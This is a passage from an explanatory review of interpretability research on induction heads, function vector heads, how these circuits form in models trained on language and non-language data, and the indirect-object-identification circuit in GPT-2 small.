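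Crosbie and Shutova measured how much giving a model ten examples, rather than none, improved its accuracy on ordinary language tasks. When the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, ablating the top 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B removed 63.8% of the improvement, while ablating random heads removed 11.8%. The pattern was the same on most of the other tasks, but not on hate-speech detection.

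These large effects in models of a realistic size show that the ablated heads matter for few-shot learning. But Crosbie and Shutova identified the heads by prefix-matching score alone. If some high-scoring heads also perform another function, the damage could come from losing that function.

### Function vector heads

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found attention heads whose output encodes the task that a prompt's examples demonstrate. Researchers now call these function vector heads.

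To find them, Todd and colleagues first run the model on many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals, and average each head's output at the last token. Next, they shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt might read "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens, Egypt:". The model is now less likely to say "Cairo", because the examples no longer show a consistent task. Finally, they replace one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and see how much of the lost probability comes back. The head's score on the shuffled prompt $\tilde p$ is

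$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y],$$

where $\bar a$ is the average output of head $a$ and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability of the right answer $y$. As an invented example, if the replacement raises the probability of "Cairo" from 0.10 to 0.16, the score is 0.06. Averaging over many prompts and tasks gives the head's overall score.

Adding the average outputs of the top heads gives the function vector for a task. For GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Todd and colleagues used just ten heads. They then gave the model a single word with no examples and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. On questions that the models answered correctly when given ten examples, average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% in Llama 2 70B. The vector for antonyms also worked inside ordinary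 sentences. After "When I think of x, I usually", with a word in place of x, GPT-J never produced the antonym without the vector, but did so 61% of the time with it.

The vector identifies the task, and other components carry it out. The same antonym vector is used for every word, so it can't contain the answers. Adding it in late layers also has much less effect, which suggests that the layers after it carry out the task.

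Function vector heads and induction heads are easy to confuse because they can attend to the same tokens. At the colon after "Egypt", an induction head would attend to "Athens" and "Beijing", the tokens that followed earlier colons. Function vector heads also attend mainly to these example answers. An induction head then makes those words more likely, while a function vector head passes on something like "name the capital". On other texts with repeated tokens, some of GPT-J's function vector heads don't show the induction pattern at all.

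Heads with high scores don't always help. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models (open models made for research) by how sensitive they were to the labels in the examples, and found that some promote the correct answer and others suppress it.

### Why the studies seemed to conflict

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score had no heads in common, and in the others they overlapped by 5–15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, the function vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors. Ablating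 a model's top induction heads is therefore likely to remove some task information as well.

To separate the two, Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads, and then did the reverse. They measured few-shot accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function vector heads reduced it substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model, and the gap grew with model size.

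By contrast, the token-loss difference depended more on induction heads than on function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed in larger models. So Olsson and colleagues could be right that induction heads produce most of the token-loss difference, at least in small models, but that would be weak evidence about their role in few-shot learning. Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy, but they didn't separate induction heads from heads that also carry task information.

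The choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement too. In the letter-string task, the right answer is always "Foo" or "Bar", and both words are in the prompt, so a head that copies can supply the answer. Copying can't supply an answer such as "Cairo" when the prompt doesn't contain it.

In a further experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the top heads running and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. With 1% of heads blocked in this way, accuracy on the repeated letter pairs fell to 65.3%, nearly as low as when they ablated the heads completely. This drop is consistent with induction, but the experiment would also have disabled the function vector mechanism, because on these tasks the blocked tokens included the examples' labels, which function vector heads attend to as well.

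Yin and Steinhardt's comparison counts a head that ranks in the top 2% on both the induction and function vector scores as a function vector head, and doesn't ablate it with the induction heads. If such a head helps partly by copying, the comparison doesn't count that contribution as induction, so the result is strongest for heads that do little besides induction.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change from a function vector head to an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function vector heads were strong.

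Yin and Steinhardt offer two possible explanations for how induction heads relate to function vector heads. Induction may be an easier mechanism that a model learns first and then replaces. Alternatively, some heads may do both jobs, with induction as part of the function vector mechanism. The first explanation doesn't account for function vector heads that never had high induction scores, and the second has trouble explaining why function vector heads with low induction scores matter so much. Yin and Steinhardt suggested removing induction heads during training to see whether function vector heads still develop.

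### Training a model that gains nothing from copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues ran a similar experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025). They trained two billion-parameter models on the same data, starting from the same random weights. One learned from every token as usual, while the other got no training signal from tokens that an induction head could predict. They named this method HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

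The method excludes a token from the loss if the same token has already followed the same predecessor in the current context. In "Aunt Sally laughed, then Aunt Sally", the second "Sally" is excluded. The second "Aunt" still counts, because "then" hasn't appeared earlier and so can't be used to predict the repetition. The model still reads the excluded tokens, but predicting them doesn't lower its loss. The rule excluded 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens, or 31.7%.

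More direct methods had failed because models still learned to copy as long as copying reduced the loss. When Şahin and colleagues penalised the attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position instead. When they reset a head's weights each time its prefix-matching score passed 0.3, a smaller model ended up with three times as many induction heads as usual.

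HAPAX suppressed copying. At the end of training, the model's accuracy at continuing a repeated sequence of random tokens was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. The reduced training signal was not the cause, because a control model trained with the same number of tokens masked at random still learned to copy. After 5,000 steps, the control model repeated random tokens with 93.5% accuracy, the ordinary model with 93.7%, and the HAPAX model with 13.3%.

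In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them suddenly. Only one head did in the HAPAX model, and its scores rose gradually. Six of the ten highest-scoring heads in the HAPAX model made the correct token less likely, compared with two of the ten in the ordinary model.

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 tasks that ask for something other than a copy of the input, such as capitals, past tenses and translations. Each prompt had five examples. On average, the HAPAX model got 19.5% right and the ordinary model 20.6%. The averages conceal large differences in both directions:

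| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6% | 42.3% |
| Present to past tense | 55.3% | 78.2% |
| Singular to plural | 63.9% | 76.6% |
| Polish to English | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 64.6% | 17.4% |
| Choosing the first of three listed words (a copying task) | 94.9% | 19.1% |

The poor result on sentiment makes sense because the task has very few possible answers and the right one usually appears among the examples, so a model can do fairly well by copying a label. Şahin and colleagues therefore repeated the tests with examples that never had the same answer as the question. On sentiment, the ordinary model fell to 2.7% and the HAPAX model rose to 36.8%. Over all 34 tasks, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%.

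That lead overstates the advantage of HAPAX. When the answer can only be positive or negative, leaving the right one out of the examples means they all show the wrong one, so a model that tends to copy will nearly always fail. The tasks on capitals and past tenses give fairer evidence, because leaving the answer out of the examples hardly changed either model's score. On these tasks, the HAPAX model, which has little ability to copy, did better than the ordinary one.

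Under the stricter test, the two models also began to improve at about the same time, so the lack of a sudden jump in induction didn't delay this kind of learning. Function vector heads formed in the HAPAX model too, and ablating them hurt few-shot accuracy more than ablating the heads with high prefix-matching scores did.

In two more pairs of runs with other random starting weights, the token-loss difference in the ordinary models peaked at 0.45 nats and then settled at about 0.42, close to what Olsson and colleagues had found. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero and then became negative, even as they learned the few-shot tasks. Şahin and colleagues also calculated the difference using only texts where induction could predict neither the 50th token nor the 500th. On these texts, the sudden jump disappeared in the ordinary model as well. The phase change in the loss therefore seems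 to be mainly the point at which a model learns to copy.

HAPAX weakened induction without eliminating it, so a little induction might still help function vector heads to form. A stricter version, which also masked near repetitions such as the same word with and without a leading space, reduced random copying by 89%. It still got 29.1% right on capitals, but averaged only 10.9% over the 34 tasks. It masked more than half of all training tokens, so the low average may be due to the loss of other useful training signal. A larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, scored similarly to those in the main experiment, with 25.2% for HAPAX and 23.0% for the ordinary model.

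### What induction heads can be credited with

Induction heads account for almost all of the token-loss difference in small attention-only models. In larger models, the best-supported claim is that they continue sequences that have occurred before. Such repetition is common, since nearly a third of the tokens in the HAPAX training data completed a pair that had already appeared in the same context. Induction heads also seem to help with few-shot tasks whose answers are in the prompt, although function vector heads may account for some of that effect. For tasks whose answers are not in the prompt, heads that do only induction contribute little in models above a billion parameters, and a model can learn many such tasks with very few strong induction heads.

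A task's dependence on induction heads can range from almost none to almost total. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences whose hidden structure they had to learn from the prompt. Ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

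Some heads also do something similar to induction, but with a rule instead of a token. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5", so that the expected answer to "3+3=" is 7. Certain heads write "add one" into the residual stream at the equals sign, through a circuit structured much like ordinary induction. The same kind of circuit appeared in several open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This supports the idea in the 2022 hypothesis that induction extends beyond literal copying, but it also makes induction heads harder to distinguish from function vector heads, because the "add one" heads both match earlier examples and pass on a task.

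How much induction heads contribute to in-context learning also depends on whether a model duplicates layers during training or reuses them. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) compared an ordinary 36-layer model with two alternatives trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One started with few layers and repeatedly duplicated some of them during training, which also duplicated its early induction heads. The other ran the same block of layers twice on each input. Ablating the heads with the highest induction scores harmed few-shot accuracy and the prediction of later tokens more in both alternatives than in the ordinary model.

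## Do induction heads need human language to form?

Induction heads can form in models trained without human language. Researchers have found them in small transformers trained on labelled pictures or random vectors, and in large ones trained on proteins. The training data has to contain pairs of tokens that recur within a context, and the second token has to follow the first reliably enough for copying to improve predictions.

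### The parts that have to come together

A previous-token head and an induction head are of little use without each other, so it isn't obvious how training could produce either one first. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how both form anyway. They trained two-layer attention-only transformers on sequences of pictures and labels. Each sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by its label, and then one of the pictures again, for which the model had to supply the label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them didn't help.

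At first the models learned only to guess between the two labels in the sequence, with 50% accuracy. After a long plateau, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100% as induction heads formed. To find the cause of the delay, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, in which they fixed part of the model's computation in its finished form from the start of training and let the rest learn. They identified three subcircuits this way. One attends to the previous token and copies it forward, one matches the query to the keys, and one copies the chosen label to the output. When the other parts were clamped, matching and copying each improved fairly smoothly.

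A product of three numbers shows why learning them together causes a plateau. Suppose training has to bring $abc$ up to 1, with the loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. The push on $a$ is then $(1-abc)\,bc$. If all three numbers are 0.1, the push is about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as strong. (Singh and colleagues used vectors, but the principle is the same.)

More kinds of picture slowed the matching subcircuit but not the copying one, while more possible labels slowed the copying subcircuit instead. Either change delayed the formation of induction heads.

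In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out the order in which the parts appear in an even simpler model. The model receives $N$ pairs of random vectors, each pair made up of an item and its label, and then has to give the label of a repeated item. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data has no preferred direction, training can change only 19 independent quantities, however large the model is. In experiments, three of these quantities, which correspond to the three subcircuits, were enough for an induction head.

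Copying to the output develops first. An untrained attention head averages over all the tokens so far, including the right label, so passing that average on already reduces the loss a little. Matching develops second. The untrained first layer also averages over the tokens so far, and a label's own item makes up a larger share of the average at that label than at any later one, where the average covers more tokens. This gives the second layer a faint signal to match on. The previous-token head develops last, and quickly, because by then a clearer signal reduces the loss a lot.

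Muşat and colleagues proved that the whole process takes time proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs roughly quadruples the time. The proof assumes that only the three quantities can change and that the repeated item always comes from the last pair.

### How much repetition is enough?

In language models, longer contexts have the opposite effect and bring induction heads sooner. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* gives a formula for the number of training updates before they begin to form:

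$$U \approx \frac{574{,}000}{B^{0.37}\, C^{0.62}}$$

$B$ is the number of sequences in each training batch and $C$ is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context length reduces the number of updates by about a third but increases the total number of tokens by about 30%. Varying model size from 50 million to 7 billion parameters made no significant difference.

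The two results are compatible. In Muşat and colleagues' task, a longer context only adds distractors. In ordinary text, it also adds repeated pairs and gives the model more tokens to learn from at each update.

The same work separates two aspects of repetition, frequency and reliability. Frequency is the share of positions where the current token has already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often a repeated token is followed by the same token as before. In "Aunt Sally laughed, then Aunt", the second "Aunt" increases frequency, and a second "Sally" after it would increase reliability.

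The researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text based on English word pairs, using a different combination of repetition frequency and reliability for each model. Induction heads formed at a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 90%, but not at a frequency of 90% and a reliability of 10%, even though completed repetitions made up 9% of tokens in both texts. This makes sense because a head that copies would be wrong nine times out of ten in the second text. At a frequency of 10%, a reliability of 30% was enough for induction heads to form.

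Another experiment used 10,000 meaningless tokens with artificial statistics. When each token was independent of the one before it, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with the frequency and reliability of repetition both at 90%. Other measures did show partial induction. When tokens depended on their predecessors, the same levels of repetition always produced induction heads.

Some other features of language mattered only in borderline cases. At a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, induction heads formed only if a few tokens were very common and most were rare, and if the tokens also fell into categories whose members had similar successors. Human languages have both features, but a program can also generate sequences that have them and carry no human meaning.

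The HAPAX training in the previous section suppressed induction heads by removing the reward for copying. Training is also less likely to produce them if another component does the copying. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a separate copying component. These models repeated random sequences better than ordinary models did, but formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13–15 in the ordinary models.

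### A task with no tokens at all

The Markov-chain models in the section on how induction heads work learned from sequences of meaningless symbols. So did the models in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024), whose sequences used two to eight symbols. These models first gave every symbol the same probability, then based their predictions on how often each symbol had occurred in the sequence. Finally, they formed induction heads and based their predictions on what had followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol.

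Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, went further and removed the symbols. Their model reads a series of random vectors $e_1, \dots, e_T$, whose entries come independently from a bell curve. A program secretly picks one position $t_0$ and constructs the query $e$ and the target $v$:

$$e = C\,e_{t_0} + \text{noise}, \qquad v = W\,e_{t_0+1} + \text{noise}$$

$C$ and $W$ are fixed matrices. The model receives the context and the query and has to predict the target. It can't match identical tokens, because no two vectors are the same, and only its correlation with the query distinguishes $e_{t_0}$. The vector after $e_{t_0}$ is independent of both $e_{t_0}$ and the query, so there is no association to memorise.

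Transformers learned the task after a plateau and a sudden drop in the loss. Previous-token heads and induction heads appeared during the drop, with the previous-token heads in an earlier layer. Gonon and colleagues varied the architecture, the number of layers (up to 32) and the context length (up to 1,024 vectors). Models failed to learn the task in some settings, but whenever a model solved it, both kinds of head had high scores.

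They also froze the inner layers of a trained model and fitted new input and output layers for a labelling task, using the same handwritten characters as Singh and colleagues. The model learned the task quickly, so the circuit it had formed on random vectors also worked on images.

### Proteins and genomes

Proteins are chains of 20 kinds of amino acid, and many contain segments that occur more than once. In *Induction Meets Biology*, Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) studied how two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, use these repeats. Both models predict a hidden amino acid from the rest of the chain, so their attention heads can attend in both directions. Each test chain contained one segment twice, with one amino acid hidden in one copy. ESM-3 predicted the hidden amino acid correctly 99.0% of the time for exact repeats in natural proteins and 79.0% for approximate ones, where evolution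 had changed up to half of the segment. ESM-C did about equally well.

The hidden position has no token to match, so the model has to rely on the tokens around it. In early layers, some heads copy information from fixed distances away, much as previous-token heads do in language models. Induction heads in the middle layers then attend to the corresponding position in the other copy and raise the probability of the amino acid there. Of the 149 heads that Pomerants and colleagues consistently found important in ESM-3, 99 attended by relative position, 43 favoured particular amino acids, and the remaining seven were induction heads.

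Many of the important neurons responded to groups of amino acids that often replace one another in evolution. The models need this information to handle approximate repeats, because the two copies no longer match exactly. The circuit for approximate repeats also handled exact ones, but the circuits for exact repeats couldn't fully handle approximate ones. The protein models thus combine a copying mechanism also found in language models with learned biological similarities between amino acids.

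The induction heads found in ESM-3, a protein model, are good evidence that natural data other than human language can produce them. Pomerants and colleagues tested the circuits by intervening on their components and found that about 17% of the components kept over 85% of ESM-3's performance on approximate repeats. Their account of how the groups of components work together relies more on attention patterns and estimated effects than on interventions.

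The evidence from genomes is weaker. Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter of DNA. They invented 100 rules for transforming strings of eight bits, such as flipping every bit, and wrote the strings in two randomly chosen DNA letters. With 128 examples in the prompt, the two larger Evo2 models got over 40% of new strings right. The largest Qwen3 language model they tested, given the same problems in digits, got nearly 35%. (The comparison may favour Evo2, which sees long runs of a few symbols all the time.)

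Evo2 can therefore learn a rule from its prompt, but Breslow and colleagues didn't look at its internal circuits. The new string never appeared among the examples, so finding an exact match and copying what followed would not reliably give the answer. Evo2 also mixes attention with convolutional layers, which combine nearby positions in a fixed way and might perform part of the computation.

### Moving the circuit to a new vocabulary

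If a language model's induction circuit contains no knowledge of words, the circuit should survive when the model's vocabulary is replaced. Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Survives the Reset*, using a 12-layer transformer with 127 million parameters. They first trained it on one of five kinds of data. They then replaced its tokenizer, token vectors and output layer, kept the attention heads and MLPs, and trained it on English. A baseline model skipped the first stage.

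Two of the five kinds of data were artificial. One was part-of-speech data, in which the researchers replaced each English word with a grammatical tag, such as the tag for a plural noun. The other was Shuffle-Dyck, a language made of 64 types of bracket. Every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket later, but pairs of different types may cross, as in "( [ ) ]".

They measured perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 100 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. After 10 million words of English, the results were as follows, using the best amount of first-stage data in each case:

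| First-stage data | Perplexity | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250.4 | – |
| English (different text) | 137.5 | 45% |
| Turkish | 157.1 | 37% |
| German | 163.4 | 35% |
| Part-of-speech tags | 199.5 | 20% |
| Bracket language | 222.6 | 11% |

German and Turkish gave most of the benefit that English did, so most of that benefit can't come from knowledge of English. The models trained on English or on tags had induction heads by the end of the first stage. Their lead over the baseline was largest while the baseline had none, and it shrank as the baseline formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words. The model trained on brackets had no induction heads at the end of the first stage, and its smaller lead peaked before any model had developed them during the English stage.

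To test whether the circuit caused the lead, Fittschen and colleagues transplanted parts of the English-trained model into a random one. They also did the reverse, replacing the same parts of the trained model with random weights. The circuit consists of two previous-token heads, four induction heads and the whole first layer, which they call layer 0. After 30 million words of English, the models had these shares of the full gain in perplexity:

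| Parts | Only these transplanted | Only these replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14% | 30% |
| The six heads | 15% | 59% |
| Layer 0 and the six heads | 79% | 6% |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37% | 28% |

The six heads work well only together with layer 0 because of how previous-token heads find their target. This model uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on position. If the query and key are otherwise the same for every token, the attention score depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between the two positions:

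$$\ell(\Delta) = \sum_p A_p \cos(\theta_p \Delta - \varphi_p)$$

Here $\theta_p$ is how far pair $p$ rotates per position, and $A_p$ and $\varphi_p$ depend on the head's weights. The head therefore needs a constant vector at every position, and the MLP in layer 0 supplies it. When Fittschen and colleagues set that MLP's output to zero, one previous-token head's score fell from 0.99 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, which keeps only the constant, the score was 1.00.

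### Building the circuit by hand

A transplanted circuit could still contain some hidden knowledge of English, so Fittschen and colleagues wrote a circuit into a random model by hand. Some heads in layer 0 copy each token into a fixed part of the residual stream, and the MLP supplies the constant. In the previous-token heads, setting $\varphi_p = \theta_p$ for the pairs that rotate fastest makes the attention score peak at a distance of one. The slowest pairs subtract a nearly fixed amount, so the score is positive one place back, about zero two places back and negative beyond that. The induction heads use the slowest pairs to match tokens because distance hardly affects those pairs.

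The hand-built induction heads had prefix-matching scores of 0.74–0.81 before any training. After 30 million words of English, the model's perplexity was 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the English-trained model and 88.4 for the baseline. The hand-built circuit thus gave 102% of the English-trained model's improvement over the baseline.

Fittschen and colleagues copied no weights, but they put the heads where the English-trained model had them and took several settings from measurements of that model on random tokens. English training therefore influenced the circuit's design, although nothing in the circuit refers to a word or a grammatical rule.

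The head start didn't last. After 300 million words of English, the English-trained model's perplexity was 32.9 and the baseline's was 33.2, a difference within the random variation between runs. By then, the best model trained on brackets had a lower perplexity, 32.2, but the experiments didn't establish why. A very short first stage could raise perplexity. After one million words of English, German or Turkish, it was 24–51% higher than the baseline's at 10 and 30 million words of the second stage. The transplants and the hand-built circuit were tested only in this one small architecture, at 30 million words.

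The bracket language shows that rule-governed data without human content isn't enough by itself for induction heads to form. The likely reason is that its repetition is unreliable. Each of its 128 tokens recurs often, but about half of all tokens open a new bracket of a random type, so what followed a bracket last time is a poor predictor of what follows it now. The model formed induction heads later, when it trained on English, but no earlier than the baseline did. Fittschen and colleagues didn't try a first stage on word-free data with reliable repetition, such as Gonon and colleagues' random vectors.

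### Training on the output of simple programs

The bracket language is one kind of procedural data, meaning data that a simple program generates. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on several other kinds and then on various tasks. One task was to recall the value paired with a given key earlier in the prompt, which is close to what an induction head does.

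Models that had first learned to repeat a sequence got only 18.8% right on recall when they kept all their weights. When Shinnick and colleagues kept only the attention layers and randomised the rest, accuracy rose to 99.0%. The useful learning was in the attention layers, and what the other layers had learned lowered accuracy.

Training on a cellular automaton called Rule 110 did little for recall but helped with adding numbers written in reverse. In Rule 110, a row of zeros and ones changes step by step, and each cell's next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. More of the benefit for reversed addition came from the MLPs than from the attention layers. Shinnick and colleagues then combined the MLPs from a model trained on Rule 110 with the attention layers from one trained to remove duplicates from a list. The combined model reached 94.4% on recall and 82.9%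 on reversed addition.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) extends this to models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Starting with just 0.1–0.3% procedural data improved later training on text, code and mathematics. Models trained this way reached the same loss with 55% of the usual amount of text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. Shuffling the procedural sequences removed the benefit in small models, so the benefit depended on the structure of the sequences. More of the benefit came from attention layers for pure code and from MLPs for natural language.

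These experiments trace the benefit to types of layer rather than particular circuits, so they don't show that induction heads were responsible. The benefit is also inconsistent. Fittschen and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar, in which the gains from bracket languages didn't hold up consistently across model sizes, tokenizers and languages. They also cite work by Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, who found that such training did no better than using the same computing power to train on more natural language. When added to the usual training, it helped only if the model then saw little text. Fittschen and colleagues' own results suggest this is partly because a ready-made circuit stops being an advantage once the baseline has learned the same circuit.

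## How does a model choose the right name in a sentence?

Most people would complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and GPT-2 small also assigns a higher probability to "Mary" than to "John". Researchers call this task indirect-object identification, because Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. An induction head would wrongly predict "the", because the last token is "to" and the earlier "to" was followed by "the".

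In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues identified the attention heads GPT-2 small uses instead. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name's average probability was only 49%, however, so the model also gave some probability to many words that were neither name.

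### Three steps and 26 heads

Wang and colleagues describe the procedure in three steps:

1. Find the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

The researchers looked for the heads responsible by working backwards from the prediction with path patching, a form of activation patching. They ran the model on the same sentence with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to", and saved each head's output. They then put one saved output into the original run, but let it affect only one destination. Using the logits as the destination identified the heads that affect them directly. The researchers then repeated the procedure with those heads as the destination to find the heads that they depend on, and so on back to the early layers.

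| Heads | Number | Where they act | What they attend to | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | "went" | first "John" | store "John" at the position after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | signal that John is repeated, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | second "John" | "went" | provide the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | 4 | final "to" | second "John" | reduce the name movers' attention to John |
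| Name movers | 3 | final "to" | mainly "Mary" | raise the logit of the name they attend to |
| Negative name movers | 2 | final "to" | names | lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | final "to" | names | take over if the name movers are ablated |

On average, the name movers put 59% of their attention on the right name. They copy almost any name. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the vectors for names by a name mover's output matrices, the same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

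At the second "John", the induction heads attend to "went", as the mechanism predicts, but they have an unusual role in this task, which is to indicate that "John" is repeated and where the name first appeared. Wang and colleagues didn't work out how the heads' output comes to carry this information.

### What the suppression signal contains

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from John in two ways. They could pass on the name itself ("avoid John") or its location ("avoid the second name"). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. For example, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" still repeats John but puts his first mention in the other place. It therefore reverses the position signal and leaves the token signal alone. The average logit differences were:

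| Token signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From unrelated names | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A simple sum fits these results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Each $S$ is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for unrelated names. Position accounts for about 70% of the total effect. Reversing only the position signal makes the model rate the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

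The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position signal. Changing the position information in their outputs had at least 88% of the effect of changing it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names had less than 8%. The token signal presumably comes from the second "John" itself, which the S-inhibition heads attend to.

The position signal is relative, since adding text before the sentence barely changed the result. Wang and colleagues expect the signal mostly encodes the distance between the two mentions of John, while *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes it as whether John's first mention comes before or after Mary's. Within a single template, the two descriptions are equivalent.

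### How complete is the explanation?

With everything outside the circuit replaced by averages, the 26 heads gave a logit difference of 3.10, or 87% of the full model's 3.56. (This is a plain ratio, without the correction for a fully ablated model in the formula given earlier.)

A faithful circuit can leave out components that do the same job as those it includes, so Wang and colleagues also tested completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two should then perform about equally well. This was true when the researchers removed random heads or a whole class of heads. But when they searched for the worst cases, they found sets of heads whose removal made the logit differences of the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, nearly the size of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads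 from several classes, and it isn't clear what the circuit is missing.

A third test, minimality, checks that every head contributes. For each head, Wang and colleagues looked for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head's contribution visible. Every head passed, but some barely did. The two weakest backup heads each changed the logit difference by 0.04, about 1% of the original.

A simpler circuit shows why Wang and colleagues needed more than one test. It had 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers and fewer duplicate-token and induction heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. But when they removed whole classes of heads from both the 13-head circuit and the full model, the full model kept far more of its performance.

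All of these tests left the MLP layers running. Removing any one MLP layer after the first had little effect on performance, but removing all of them made the model favour the wrong name, with a logit difference of −1.1. The circuit therefore explains how information moves between positions, but the task also depends on other computation in the MLPs.

### Do backup heads switch on?

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The researchers suggested that the model gained this ability to compensate from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

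Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation, in which nothing has to switch on. They vary the strength $\lambda$ of an important component's signal, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between the two possible answers) to −1 (reversed). Over this range, the contribution of many later components follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

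If $\gamma$ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which partly cancels the signal even in the intact model. For example, if own were 0.2 and $\gamma$ were −0.5, the component would contribute −0.3 in normal operation and +0.2 once the signal was gone. An ablation study would show only the change from harmful to helpful, which looks like a repair.

Most of the evidence comes from true-or-false questions in four larger models. In the name circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that the negative name movers did less harm after the name movers were removed, and that one negative name mover began to help. The negative name movers seem to be a case of copy suppression, which a later section covers. The other three of the ten heads need another explanation.

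### The same task in a very small model

Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny models with no MLP neurons from scratch on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence had two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker. The model then had to give the name that wasn't repeated. The vocabulary had only six names, so there were 60 possible sequences.

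A model with a single head gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. A model with two heads in the same layer got every sequence right. Adhikari found that the output of the first head was closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and that of the second was closest to their difference. Adding the two cancels the wrong name:

$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}$$

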